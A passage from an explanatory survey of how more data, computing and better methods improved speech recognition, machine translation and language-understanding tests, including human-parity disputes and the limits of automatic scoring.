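Researchers' other hope was more training data, and they had a slogan for it: "There's no data like more data." Roger Moore asked how much more in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2003). He used results from Lori Lamel and her colleagues in France, who had trained a broadcast-news recogniser on increasing amounts of speech. In one series, the error rate fell from 26.4% with 8 hours to 21.0% with 140 hours. It fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the hours, by a little over four percentage points for each tenfold increase.

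Moore extended the lines until they reached zero. They reached it at 3 to 10 million hours of speech in that series and a similar one, and at 600,000 to 800,000 hours in a later set of experiments.

Moore then used studies of families and admittedly crude guesses about adults to estimate that a person hears about 1,000 hours of speech by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 150,000 by eighty. A ten-year-old understands speech well, but a recogniser trained on 10,000 hours would still get 10–20% of the words wrong. Eliminating the errors would take between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening. He concluded that collecting more data was not a satisfactory solution, and that the field needed methods that would change the slope of the line.

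Even people don't reach zero errors. A bigger problem is that Moore extended the straight line from 140 hours to millions. A power law, in which each tenfold increase in hours removes the same *fraction* of the errors, fits the series just quoted about as well, missing none of the five points by more than half a percentage point. Reaching 2% errors would take about 3 million hours under the straight line but hundreds of trillions under the power law. Nobody could tell from the data which was right, but if it was the power law, Moore had been far too optimistic about the methods of his day.

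### "Rest in Peas" and its critics

Robert Fortner's 2010 essay *Rest in Peas* declared speech recognition dead, citing the flat Switchboard curve. Fortner wrote that accuracy had topped out at 80% in 2001, against as much as 98% for people, and that adding data or computing power "made no difference". Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had checked again in 2006 and found no change, and DARPA had moved its funding elsewhere. People had expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, but Fortner concluded that recognising speech now seemed to require artificial intelligence first.

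People in the industry answered within days. kmaclean (2010), in *Speech Recognition in the News*, reproduced a reply by Jeff Foley of Nuance, which sold the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking. Foley mainly complained that Fortner never defined the task. Dictation by one person into a close microphone is a different problem from overhearing two people on the phone, and accuracy at dictation was far above 80%. He also rejected the claim that the core technology hadn't changed since the 1960s, because hidden Markov models applied to individual speech sounds had made the product possible.

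In Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, likewise called an accuracy figure meaningless outside a well-defined context. He said funding had shifted after the September 2001 attacks towards interpreting huge volumes of foreign speech and text for security, rather than drying up. Gizmodo's *Speech Recognition Isn't Dead* pointed out that Fortner had barely mentioned mobile phones, where people were increasingly using speech.

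The sharpest objection came from a reader on EconLog (2010), who checked the NIST chart and found that Fortner had picked a curve that ended in 2002. That curve couldn't show a plateau because it stopped, and another curve for conversational speech continued to 2004 and was still falling. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* supports the reader on the dates. Fortner had given 2002 as the last year of conversational benchmarks, but it lists tests on telephone conversation in 2003 and 2004 and on meetings as late as 2009.

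The critics were right about the chart and about the need to name a task, but none of them cited a recogniser that had got much better at telephone conversation since 2001. The same EconLog reader wrote that he couldn't believe much faster computers with more memory wouldn't help, which is a statement of faith. The results from 1998 and from Lamel's group suggest that Fortner overstated a real problem. Under the old methods, more computing and more data did improve recognition, but only very slightly for the effort.

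### What ended the stall

The change came a little over a year after the essay. Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu, mostly working at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, described it in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (2011). They kept the hidden Markov model but used a neural network with seven hidden layers to score how well each slice of sound fitted each hidden state. Older systems had done this with Gaussian mixtures, a kind of statistical formula. They trained the old and new versions on the same 309 hours of Switchboard calls. On telephone conversations from NIST's 2003 test, the error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%.

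More data can't explain the drop of a third, because the data stayed the same. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) compares the result with the 18.6% error rate of an older type of system trained on 2,000 hours of speech. The new component therefore lowered the error rate at least as much as using six times as much training speech would have.

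The 2011 breakthrough depended on computing as well as on method. Neural networks were already in use for speech, and the machine result for spoken letters in Lippmann's table came from one trained in 1990 on 3,120 recordings of single letters. The 2011 network was the first large and deep enough for conversation, and training it on hundreds of hours of speech was practical only because graphics processors had become fast enough. Computing contributed by making an existing method usable at that size, which is not the role that a chart of error against computing would suggest.

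The new method also got more out of extra data. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) at the Chinese company Baidu dropped the hidden Markov model altogether in *Deep Speech 2* and trained a single network to turn sound into letters. They varied only the amount of training speech:

| Hours of training speech | Errors, ordinary speech | Errors, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | 51.0% |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 23.0% |
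| 12,000 | 8.5% | 13.6% |

Error fell by about 40% as the training speech grew from 1,200 hours to 12,000. In the experiments Moore used, a tenfold increase removed roughly 17–22% of the errors once the recogniser had a few dozen hours of speech. The tests differ, so the error rates themselves aren't comparable, but the steeper decline is what Moore had said the field needed. Training one of Baidu's models required tens of exaFLOPs (around 10¹⁹ operations), which would have taken a single graphics processor three to six weeks, so Baidu spread the work over many processors to finish in days.

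So the stall ended through a combination of changes that could not substitute for one another. Faster processors made it possible to train deep networks, deep networks made additional data useful, and using that data took still more computing. Under the old method, more data and more computing had each brought poor returns.

Levinson was only partly right. As he argued, refining the existing systems was not enough, but the new systems worked without making meaning their central concern. Seide's group and Baidu both trained networks to do transcription, the task Levinson had compared to computing the positions of planets.

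### Did machines match people?

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech recogniser had reached human parity, meaning that its error rate matched that of people on the same test. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) compares the recogniser with professional transcribers on recordings from a standard NIST test. The transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the recogniser got 5.8% and 11.0% wrong.

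IBM disputed this a few months later. Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* reported that IBM's system had reached 5.5%, down from 6.9% a year earlier and lower than Microsoft's. But IBM had also remeasured human error at 5.1%, so by its own account it hadn't reached parity. The gap between the machine and people was larger on CallHome, where Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, gave 10.3% for the machine and 6.8% for the best transcriber. They also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test recordings appeared in the training recordings, so the system had been trained on their voices. CallHome had no such overlap. Microsoft reduced its Switchboard error to 5.1% that August.

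By then, estimates of the human error rate on Switchboard were 4%, 5.1% and 5.9%, depending on who transcribed the recordings and how carefully. These estimates differed by more than the gap between machines and people that the two companies were arguing about.

The reference transcripts also contained errors. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022) corrected them and changed the scoring rules. Commercial recognisers then had error rates below 5%, and the record for a research system dropped below 3%. Many of the errors counted in the parity contest had therefore been mistakes in the reference, or harmless differences that the official rules counted as wrong. These problems shifted scores by more than half a percentage point, so the benchmark could not settle a dispute over a difference that small.

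The other objection was that one test is too narrow. The essay *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* compares the parity claim to declaring that a self-driving car drives as well as a person after testing it in one town, on a sunny day without traffic. ISIP had already warned in a slide from 2000 that recognisers typically did two to four times worse in the field than in evaluations. Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues still found in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021) that systems with impressive benchmark results struggled to generalise to other uses.

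By 2017, machines seem to have matched ordinary professional transcribers on a familiar set of phone calls. That was well ahead of Levinson's 40 to 50 years, but it was a much smaller achievement than the one he had in mind.

### Hundreds of thousands of hours

OpenAI's Whisper, from 2022, went after breadth. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, gathered 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that came with transcripts of uneven quality. They also trained models of the same size on smaller samples:

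| Hours of training audio | Errors, English | Errors, many languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

For English, the first fourfold increase halved the errors, while the last increase, more than twelvefold, removed only 9% of those that remained. Recognition of other languages was still improving at that point because each had far less audio.

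The benefit of training on varied recordings is easy to miss. On clean audiobook recordings, the largest Whisper model had an error rate of 2.7%, the same as wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model that had been tuned on audiobooks. On thirteen other English tests, including phone calls, meetings and regional speech, Whisper averaged 12.8% and wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3%. The audiobook test alone would have shown no gain from the extra data and computing.

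Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data fall within the range Moore calculated in 2003 and equal about four and a half lifetimes of listening by his measure. A later version used about 5 million hours, most of it transcribed by an earlier version of Whisper. Microsoft's 2016 system needed only about 2,000 hours of conversation, roughly what a child has heard by age three. Once the method had changed, Moore's estimate proved far too high for a single kind of speech from familiar voices. For a recogniser that can handle almost any speaker, the estimate looks surprisingly good, although he derived it from one broadcast-news test and a method that nobody uses any more.

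Noise was among the worst conditions for machines in Lippmann's comparison. Patman and Chodroff (2024) ran a similar experiment in *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, comparing British listeners with machines on speech in artificial noise, speech in pub noise and speech from people wearing face masks. The listeners beat wav2vec 2.0 and the small version of Whisper, but the large version beat them in every condition except pub noise.

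### What a larger model buys

Whisper's data curve came from models of the same size. In *OWLS*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) varied size and data separately, training 13 models on public recordings in 150 languages. To compare sizes, they trained models of seven sizes, from 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters, on the same 180,000 hours. To compare amounts of data, they trained models with 1 billion parameters on between 11,250 and 360,000 hours. All the models used the same settings and number of training steps, so doubling the parameters roughly doubled the computing.

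For each language they fitted a power law:

WER = β × parameters^α

Here α is negative and differs between languages. The fitted curves accounted for about 95% of the variation in error across model sizes. Hours of training speech accounted for only about 50% of the variation in error between languages, partly because some languages have more regular spelling than others. Spanish and Italian, for example, need less data than English and French.

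On six English tests, average error fell from 12.1% with the 0.25-billion-parameter model to 6.3% with the 9-billion model. Error roughly halved with 36 times the parameters, which gives a power-law exponent of roughly −0.18. Most of the gain came below 2 billion parameters, and from 2 billion to 9 billion, error fell by only 11%. On clean audiobooks, the 18-billion model was no better than the 9-billion model (2.0% against 1.9%), and doubling the data as well left its error at 2.0%.

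Languages with little data gained the most in absolute terms. In the 50 languages with the least training speech, each with under 35 hours, the average error fell from 59% to 45% as the model grew from 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. Most of the Chinese training data was a poor match for Taiwanese Mandarin, on which error fell from 50.2% with the smallest model to 18.7% with the largest.

Chen and colleagues examined what the larger models had learned. Chinese and Japanese have many words that sound alike but are written differently. When the researchers converted all the output to a single phonetic spelling, small models did nearly as well as large ones, but the large models were much better at choosing the right characters. The extra parameters therefore did little to help the models recognize sounds and mostly helped them work out from context which written form was meant. This use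 of context is closer to what Levinson was asking for than anything in the 2011 systems, though it came from a larger model doing the same transcription task.

Scale left some things unfixed:

- With one hour of Japanese speech paired with English translations in the training data, no model learned to translate Japanese speech well.
- When speakers mixed English with another language, larger models helped with Portuguese and others in the Latin alphabet, but not with Chinese.
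- On Quechua, which was absent from the training data, the 18-billion model did no better than the smallest one (41.3% of characters wrong against 36.9%). It pulled ahead only when the researchers supplied it with a few transcribed examples.
- More hours of the same kind of speech soon stopped helping. Korean, Polish and Dutch had all levelled off, then improved sharply when the researchers added 180,000 hours from YouTube.

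Chen and colleagues attribute the last result to the greater diversity of the YouTube speech. This is plausible for Dutch, where the new recordings less than doubled the total hours. It is less clear for Korean, where the hours rose from 1,000 to nearly 12,000, so the added quantity may explain much of the result.

The training method also matters. Many recent recognisers join a speech network to a large language model, whose knowledge can help choose the words. In *Efficient Scaling for LLM-based ASR*, Mu, Shao and colleagues (2025) tried different orders for training the parts of such a system on 10,000 hours of Chinese speech. The common approach, which connects everything and ends by training all the parts together, got 10.4% of characters wrong. Training the speech network by itself first lowered this to 8.2%, removing 21% of the errors with half the computing. With this better method,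 doubling the computing by using more data lowered the error from 9.3% to 8.2%, a 12% reduction.

### Where the errors are now

Error rates on speech read aloud in a quiet room no longer differ much between systems. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested current dictation systems on 107 speakers reading a passage in a studio, and all had error rates between 0.8% and 2.5%. When the same speakers whispered the passage, error rates rose by less than one percentage point for Gemini, ElevenLabs, Meta and several others, but four systems left out whispered words. One version of Whisper went from 1.0% to 42.9%, almost entirely because of missing words. A separate program that checks whether anyone is speaking before the audio reaches the recogniser had discarded the whispers, so a better recogniser would not have helped.

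Accents and dialects remain a weak point. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues ran interviews with Black and white Americans through five large companies' systems and found average error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are now old. Two years later, Whisper had an error rate of 16% on a collection of African American speech, still six times its rate on audiobooks. Speech is even harder to recognize when people talk over each other at a distance from the microphone. The same Whisper model got 17% of the words wrong in recorded meetings where each person wore a headset, and 36% in similar meetings recorded with a single microphone in the room.

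Some speech is hard for people as well as machines. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a recogniser for one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight strangers who tried to transcribe this speaker made more errors than there were characters in the correct transcript. Four of the speaker's assistants had an average character error rate of 71%. The best assistant's rate was 42%, significantly better than the recogniser's, but that assistant had the advantage of knowing what the speaker was likely to say.

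Recognisers that spell words by joining fragments can also get names wrong, producing a plausible name instead of the right one. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* gives an example from a radio show's closing credits, where YouTube's automatic transcript changed "Candice" to "Candace". This is a single word error in a long programme, and it mainly affects the person named.

Invented text is more serious. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and that 38% of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Recognisers of the 1990s produced visible nonsense when they failed. An experiment by Chen and colleagues helps to explain the difference. They played their models speech in Afrikaans, Thai and Vietnamese while labelling it as English,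 and asked volunteers to rate from 1 to 5 how much sense the output made. The smallest model scored 1.9 and the 9-billion-parameter model 4.8. Given an Afrikaans sentence about the citizens of Vatican City being Roman Catholic, the smallest model wrote "Alabarkers fan diva", which a reader would suspect even without hearing the recording. The 9-billion-parameter model wrote "All the birds catch the worm", which is also entirely wrong but would not make that reader suspicious.

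## Translation: from steady gains per doubling to disputed parity with people

Translation was one of the first language tasks people tried on computers. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English, using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. The organisers had picked sentences that the rules could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, thought machines might be translating in several important fields within three to five years. US agencies spent roughly $20 million on machine translation over the next decade, then asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the results. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found machine translation slower, less accurate and twice as expensive as human translation. The committee saw no shortage of human translators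 and no prospect of a useful system any time soon, and most of the funding stopped. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had already argued that a program without knowledge of the world could not translate well, however fast it ran.

### Half a point for each doubling

In the late 1980s researchers at IBM replaced the hand-written rules with statistics. A statistical system gives each candidate translation a score and picks the highest:

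score = P(source sentence | candidate) × P(candidate)

The first factor comes from a translation model, which learns from texts that people have translated. The second comes from a language model, which learns from text in the target language alone and gives higher probability to sentences that someone might write. Text in one language is much easier to find than translated text, so the language model was the obvious part to scale.

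*Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, by Brants, Popat and colleagues at Google (2007), describes a model that counted sequences of up to five words. To score a word, the model divided the count of the five-word sequence ending in that word by the count of the first four words. If the full sequence had never occurred, it dropped the earliest word, tried again and multiplied the result by 0.4. The researchers called this "Stupid Backoff" because they had at first thought that anything so simple couldn't work. The scores aren't proper probabilities, but the method needed little computation, and with enough text it came close to the best standard method. Counting 237 million words took 100 machines 20 minutes. Counting 1.8 trillion words from the web took 1,500 machines a day, about 1,100 times as much machine time.

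In Arabic-to-English translation, each doubling of the training text added 0.4 to 0.7 BLEU points when the text was news or came from translated documents, but only 0.15 points when it was general web text. These returns are logarithmic, so at 0.5 points per doubling, ten times the text adds 1.7 points, and at the web rate it adds 0.5.

In *Learning Performance of a Machine Translation System*, Turchi, De Bie and Cristianini (2008) investigated what limited such systems. They trained Moses, a widely used open-source system, on growing portions of the European Parliament's proceedings in Spanish and English, and again found that gains shrank with each additional sentence. Moses scored far higher on sentences from its own training data, so it could represent good translations. Adding noise to the probabilities it had learned made the translations only slightly worse, so more precise estimates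 wouldn't have helped much. The remaining problem was words and phrases missing from the training data.

Adding more of the same text fixes that only slowly because word frequencies follow Zipf's law. The thousandth most common English word turns up about once in 10,000 words, and the hundred-thousandth about once in a million, so each new batch of text consists mostly of words the system already knows. Turchi and colleagues doubted that larger datasets of the same kind, or better statistics, would bring significant improvements. They suggested adding linguistic rules, or having the system choose which sentences people should translate for it next.

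### A steeper curve

Neural translation changed the slope. A single network reads the source sentence and writes the translation word by word, with no separate tables of phrases. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Philipp Koehn and Rebecca Knowles trained a neural system and a phrase-based statistical one on the same English–Spanish data, in amounts from 0.4 million to 386 million words:

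| Words of training text | Phrase-based, BLEU | Neural, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 386 million | about 28.5 | 31.1 |

The neural system gained about 1.4 points with each of the last four doublings, while the phrase-based system gained a little under one. Adding a very large language model brought the phrase-based system to 30.4 on the full data, still below the neural system's score.

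The first row shows the drawback of the steeper curve. With little data, the neural system was useless, and readers could not tell this from its output alone. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy to counter Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. Anyone who had measured returns only with that little data would have dismissed the method.

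Google researchers then looked for scaling laws like those for language models. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers of many sizes on a very large collection of translated web text. These networks have an encoder, which reads the source, and a decoder, which writes the translation. The loss followed this formula, with E and D for the number of parameters in each half:

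loss = floor + k × E^−p × D^−q

The exponents p and q differ, so two models with the same total number of parameters have different losses if they divide those parameters differently.

Whether lower loss brought better BLEU scores depended on which language the test text was originally written in. Some test pairs start from a German text that was translated into English, so a system translating it back is scored against natural German. On these pairs, both loss and BLEU kept improving with system size. Other pairs start from an English text, so the German reference is itself a translation. There the loss kept falling, but BLEU stopped rising beyond a certain size. This second case is closer to normal use, because people usually want to translate text originally written in the source language. The flat BLEU score doesn't prove that the translations had stopped improving, since a more natural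 translation may share fewer words with a stiff reference. But a forecast of loss no longer predicted BLEU, the score that most researchers reported.

### An exponent near 50

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues give the most pessimistic estimate of returns to computing in translation. They compared published results on five tasks with the computing each system had used. For English-to-French translation, they treated 100 minus the BLEU score as an error rate, so the best system at the time had an error rate of 54.4%. They found that compute grew as roughly the 50th power of performance, defined as 1 / error, so halving the error would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the compute.

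Thompson and colleagues projected that reducing the error from 54.4% to 10% would take about 10³¹ times the compute if the relation is a power law. It would take 10⁹⁵ times if compute instead grows exponentially with performance, a model that fitted the data about equally well. They did not expect anyone to attempt this and presented the figures as evidence that the field needed more efficient methods.

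The exponent's value is unreliable. Few papers reported how many operations they had used, so the researchers estimated this by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and the running time. Such estimates can be badly wrong. The article gives a figure of more than two million processor-hours for one translation system, the Evolved Transformer, but Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) showed in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the estimate behind this figure was far too high. For English-to-German, the published systems used such similar amounts of computing that the researchers could not fit a slope. Unlike Ghorbani's group, they also did not hold the method fixed.

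The larger problem is the definition of error. An error of 10% means a BLEU score of 90, which even a good human translator would not reach, because BLEU penalises correct translations that are worded differently from the reference. Nobody knows what error perfect translations would have on this test, but suppose, for illustration, that it is 40%. Halving the avoidable error would then mean reaching 47.2%, which takes about 1,200 times the compute with an exponent of 50. That is still a large increase for the gain, but it is twelve orders of magnitude smaller than the headline figure.

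### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, six weeks after Douglas Hofstadter criticised Google Translate in *The Atlantic* as shallow, Microsoft said its new system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between human raters' scores for machine translations and their scores for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers rated the translations one sentence at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. The best version of the system, which combined the output of several networks, averaged close to 69, as did the professional translations.

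Two groups re-examined the same translations within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, asked professional translators which of two versions they preferred, showing them either single sentences or whole articles. These are the results for faithfulness to the source:

| Shown to the translators | Preferred the machine | Preferred the human | No preference |
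|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 50% | 41% | 9% |
| Whole documents | 37% | 52% | 11% |

The machine's lead on single sentences was not statistically significant, but the human lead on documents was. The translators preferred the human version for fluency in both conditions. Some errors are visible only across sentences. In one article, the machine translated the name of a single WeChat service three different ways, each defensible when read alone.

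*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) identified further problems with the claim of parity. About half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-professionals did.

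Microsoft's result held when crowd workers read isolated sentences, half of them in translated Chinese, but failed when the test came closer to what translators are hired to do. The system and the computing power behind it were the same in both tests.

### Human translators in the yearly competition

The best recent evidence comes from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which gives new texts to all entrants and has people rate the translations. Its recent tests take both objections into account by using texts originally written in the source language and showing them to raters in context. For most languages, raters mark each error as minor or major and then give a score from 0 to 100.

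Under these stricter conditions, human translators have lost ground. WMT groups the best entries in each language pair into a winning cluster, whose members the ratings cannot reliably separate. In 2024, human translations reached that cluster in 7 of 11 pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2024). In 2025 they reached it in only 6 of 15, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it in 14 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). The organisers had picked news, speech and social-media texts that looked hard for machines, so an easy test can't explain the result. But the language pairs changed between the two years, and each human entry came from particular translators working on a particular commission, so the results don't show that Gemini would have beaten the best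 available translator.

The 2026 ratings suggest the opposite. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed them for 16 language pairs and ranked translations people made from scratch first. Machine output corrected by people came eighth, or second if each document counts equally. Its rank rises because a spoken clip counts as one rated item while a software file can contain 37, so counting documents equally gives more weight to the clips, where machines do worst.

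Spoken clips are hard for machines partly because many systems work from an automatic transcript with speech recognition errors, while raters judge the translation against the video. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots. Speech was also the hardest kind of material in 2025. Literary text was the easiest, although the English literary text consisted of two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site.

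The human lead in 2026 is also less certain than it looks. Only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations, so the human average covers different texts from the averages of most machine entries. WMT (2026) had also encouraged translators to start from machine output and dropped human references for many languages, so there are fewer and fewer independent human translations to compare machines with.

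WMT (2025)'s phrase "nearly human" seems a fair description of machine translation for widely used languages and general text. The same organisers call the task far from solved in finance, law and science, where the translator must use the right term every time. WMT (2026) also warns that general tests sometimes fail to distinguish machine from human translation while their average scores hide serious errors.

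### Languages with less text

Kanojia's team set out to build reference translations without human translators. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used automatic scoring programs to pick the best version of each. A language detector flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine were false alarms where it mistook Indonesian for Malay. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. Of the 198 meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in the wrong language, almost all of them in Russian. For each affected language, the wrong version was in a neighbouring language with far more training text.

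After the team penalised wrong-language output, it mostly chose translations from the large general models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for Armenian and Kazakh. Human raters placed those translations within about one and three points, respectively, of the strongest competing systems, closer than in most other pairs. Belarusian remained nine points behind. The small specialised translation models in the pool often failed where the large general ones did not, which suggests that scale matters most for languages with little text, as it did for speech recognition. None of these three pairs has a human translation for comparison, so the distance from human quality is unknown.

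### When the grader is also a program

The wrong-language winners are an extreme case of a general weakness. A developer can generate many candidates for each sentence and submit the one that a scoring program rates highest, which raises the score even if readers notice no improvement. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) carried a warning about this. In that ranking, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair, but human raters then placed it well below the leaders. The top automatic scorer of 2024 also did not win in every case when people judged the translations. For 2026 the organisers stopped publishing an automatic ranking in advance.

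Kanojia and colleagues found that scoring programs are poor at telling good translations apart. On the 2025 entries, three programs matched human raters' choice of the better of two translations 56–58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. MetricX, the program the team trusted most, gave its highest average score to TranslateGemma, a model with 27 billion parameters. Human raters gave the TranslateGemma translations that the team submitted an average of 54, compared with 79 for GPT-5.5's translations and 81 for Gemini's. The documents for which the program had chosen small models were no harder than the others, since Gemini's own entry scored about the same on both.

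*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that another automatic judge ranked corrected machine output first on average and human translation from scratch around 13th, whereas human raters had put translation from scratch at the top.

Automatic scores still work for coarser comparisons, such as ranking systems. When Kanojia's team ranked 30 systems by a simple measure of shared letter sequences, the order agreed well with the human ranking. The correlation was 0.83 using the team's machine-made reference translations and 0.82 using human ones. The BLEU curves of 2007 and 2017 therefore still have some value, since they compared systems that were often many points apart. But this kind of measure can't show how much another tenfold increase in compute improves systems that already translate well.

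### Size, training and extra attempts

This matters when estimating returns to scale from current results. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) compares the Canadian company Cohere's new translation model with others on the 2026 texts. The scores come from GEMBA, which uses a language model to grade translations. Several of the models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and the number activated determines how much compute each token takes.

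| Model | Parameters, total | Parameters, active | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate | 218 billion | 25 billion | 83.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 81.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 31 billion | 79.5 |
| Command A+ | 218 billion | 25 billion | 76.5 |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 76.5 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128 billion | 128 billion | 75.7 |
| Command A Translate (2025) | 111 billion | 111 billion | 70.0 |

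Neither column of sizes predicts the score. North Small Translate and Command A+ have the same foundation and size, and the seven-point gap between them comes from additional training aimed at translation. Cohere's translation model from the previous year used more than four times the compute per token and scored almost 14 points lower. These are the company's figures for its own product, and rankings can change with the automatic judge. Google Translate comes 14th of 16 systems under GEMBA but third under xCOMET, though on an older set of texts. Still, the judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large between models with the same foundation.

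Part of Cohere's recipe resembles what Turchi's group proposed in 2008. After the first stage of training, the model could translate more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, and it could learn little more from a random sample. So the developers kept only documents on which an early version made serious mistakes or did worse than a human translator.

Teams can also use extra compute while translating. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models write a series of candidates for each passage, each meant to refine the last, then compare them in pairs and select the one with the most votes. Ten candidates require 45 comparisons per passage. The entry was among the six strongest in the human ratings that Kanojia's team analysed, but it finished roughly 1.5 to 3 points behind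 Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cohere's optional version, which adds steps of this general kind, raised its GEMBA score from 83.6 to 84.4.

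## Tests of language understanding: smooth loss, uneven abilities

In Google's translation experiments, loss sometimes kept falling after BLEU scores had stopped rising. Tests of language understanding show a similar mismatch between loss and scores. Loss is an average over a large body of text, and only a small part of that text is relevant to any one skill, so loss can fall smoothly while the score on a particular task stays flat, jumps or drops.

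### A billion words for "then" and "than"

Grammar checkers have to pick the right word from a set that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". At Microsoft Research, Banko and Brill (2001) used this task in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* to test the effect of much more training text. Nobody has to label the examples by hand, because the writer of any well-edited text has already chosen the right word. The program hides that word and learns to predict it from the words around it. Earlier researchers had trained on less than a million words. Banko and Brill collected a billion and tested the trained programs on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

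They trained four methods on growing portions of the text. Averaged over ten sets of words, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and it was still rising at a billion words. A second paper, Banko and Brill's *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, compares five methods. The worst of them, trained on about 20 million words, beat the best method trained on one million.

The ranking of the methods changed too. The simplest method, which counted which word had most often appeared between the same two neighbours, was among the best with a million words but the worst with a billion. Most papers in the field at the time compared methods on a million words or less, so their rankings were a poor guide to which method would do best with more text.

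The average over ten sets also hides large differences between them. Banko and Brill give separate figures for two:

| Words to choose between | Errors, 1 million words of training | Errors, 1 billion words |
|---|---|---|
| then / than | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| among / between | 18.2% | 9.8% |

Training on a thousand times as much text removed two-thirds of the errors on the first pair and a little under half on the second. The gains differed even though the two tasks are very similar and used the same training text and the same kind of program.

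More text helped only when its labels were right. In another experiment, ten classifiers trained on a million words labelled the rest of the text, and the researchers kept the examples on which all ten agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2% to 97.2% with 100 million words of this text, then fell to 95.9% with 500 million. When they also kept the examples on which the classifiers disagreed, accuracy fell to 76%.

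Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that never appeared in the training text, so more text might have fixed the error. In 42%, the nearby words weren't enough to determine the right choice. For example, "evaluate weather reports" looks much like the start of "evaluate whether reports are accurate", and the program used too little of the sentence to tell them apart. More training text would not fix these errors, but a program that used more of the sentence might.

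They concluded that the field should put more effort into collecting text and less into comparing methods on small samples. A 2002 reply, *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested whether a billion words of text is enough to estimate how often each word occurs. That was enough for many words, but the estimates for some never settled.

### The Winograd schemas

Choosing between "then" and "than" takes little knowledge of the world. In 2010 the AI researcher Hector Levesque proposed a test meant to require a lot of it. He took the idea from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. One reads "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." The other replaces "feared" with "advocated".

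"They" means the councilmen when the verb is "feared" and the demonstrators when it is "advocated". Readers seem to work this out from knowing why councils refuse permits. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped create the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

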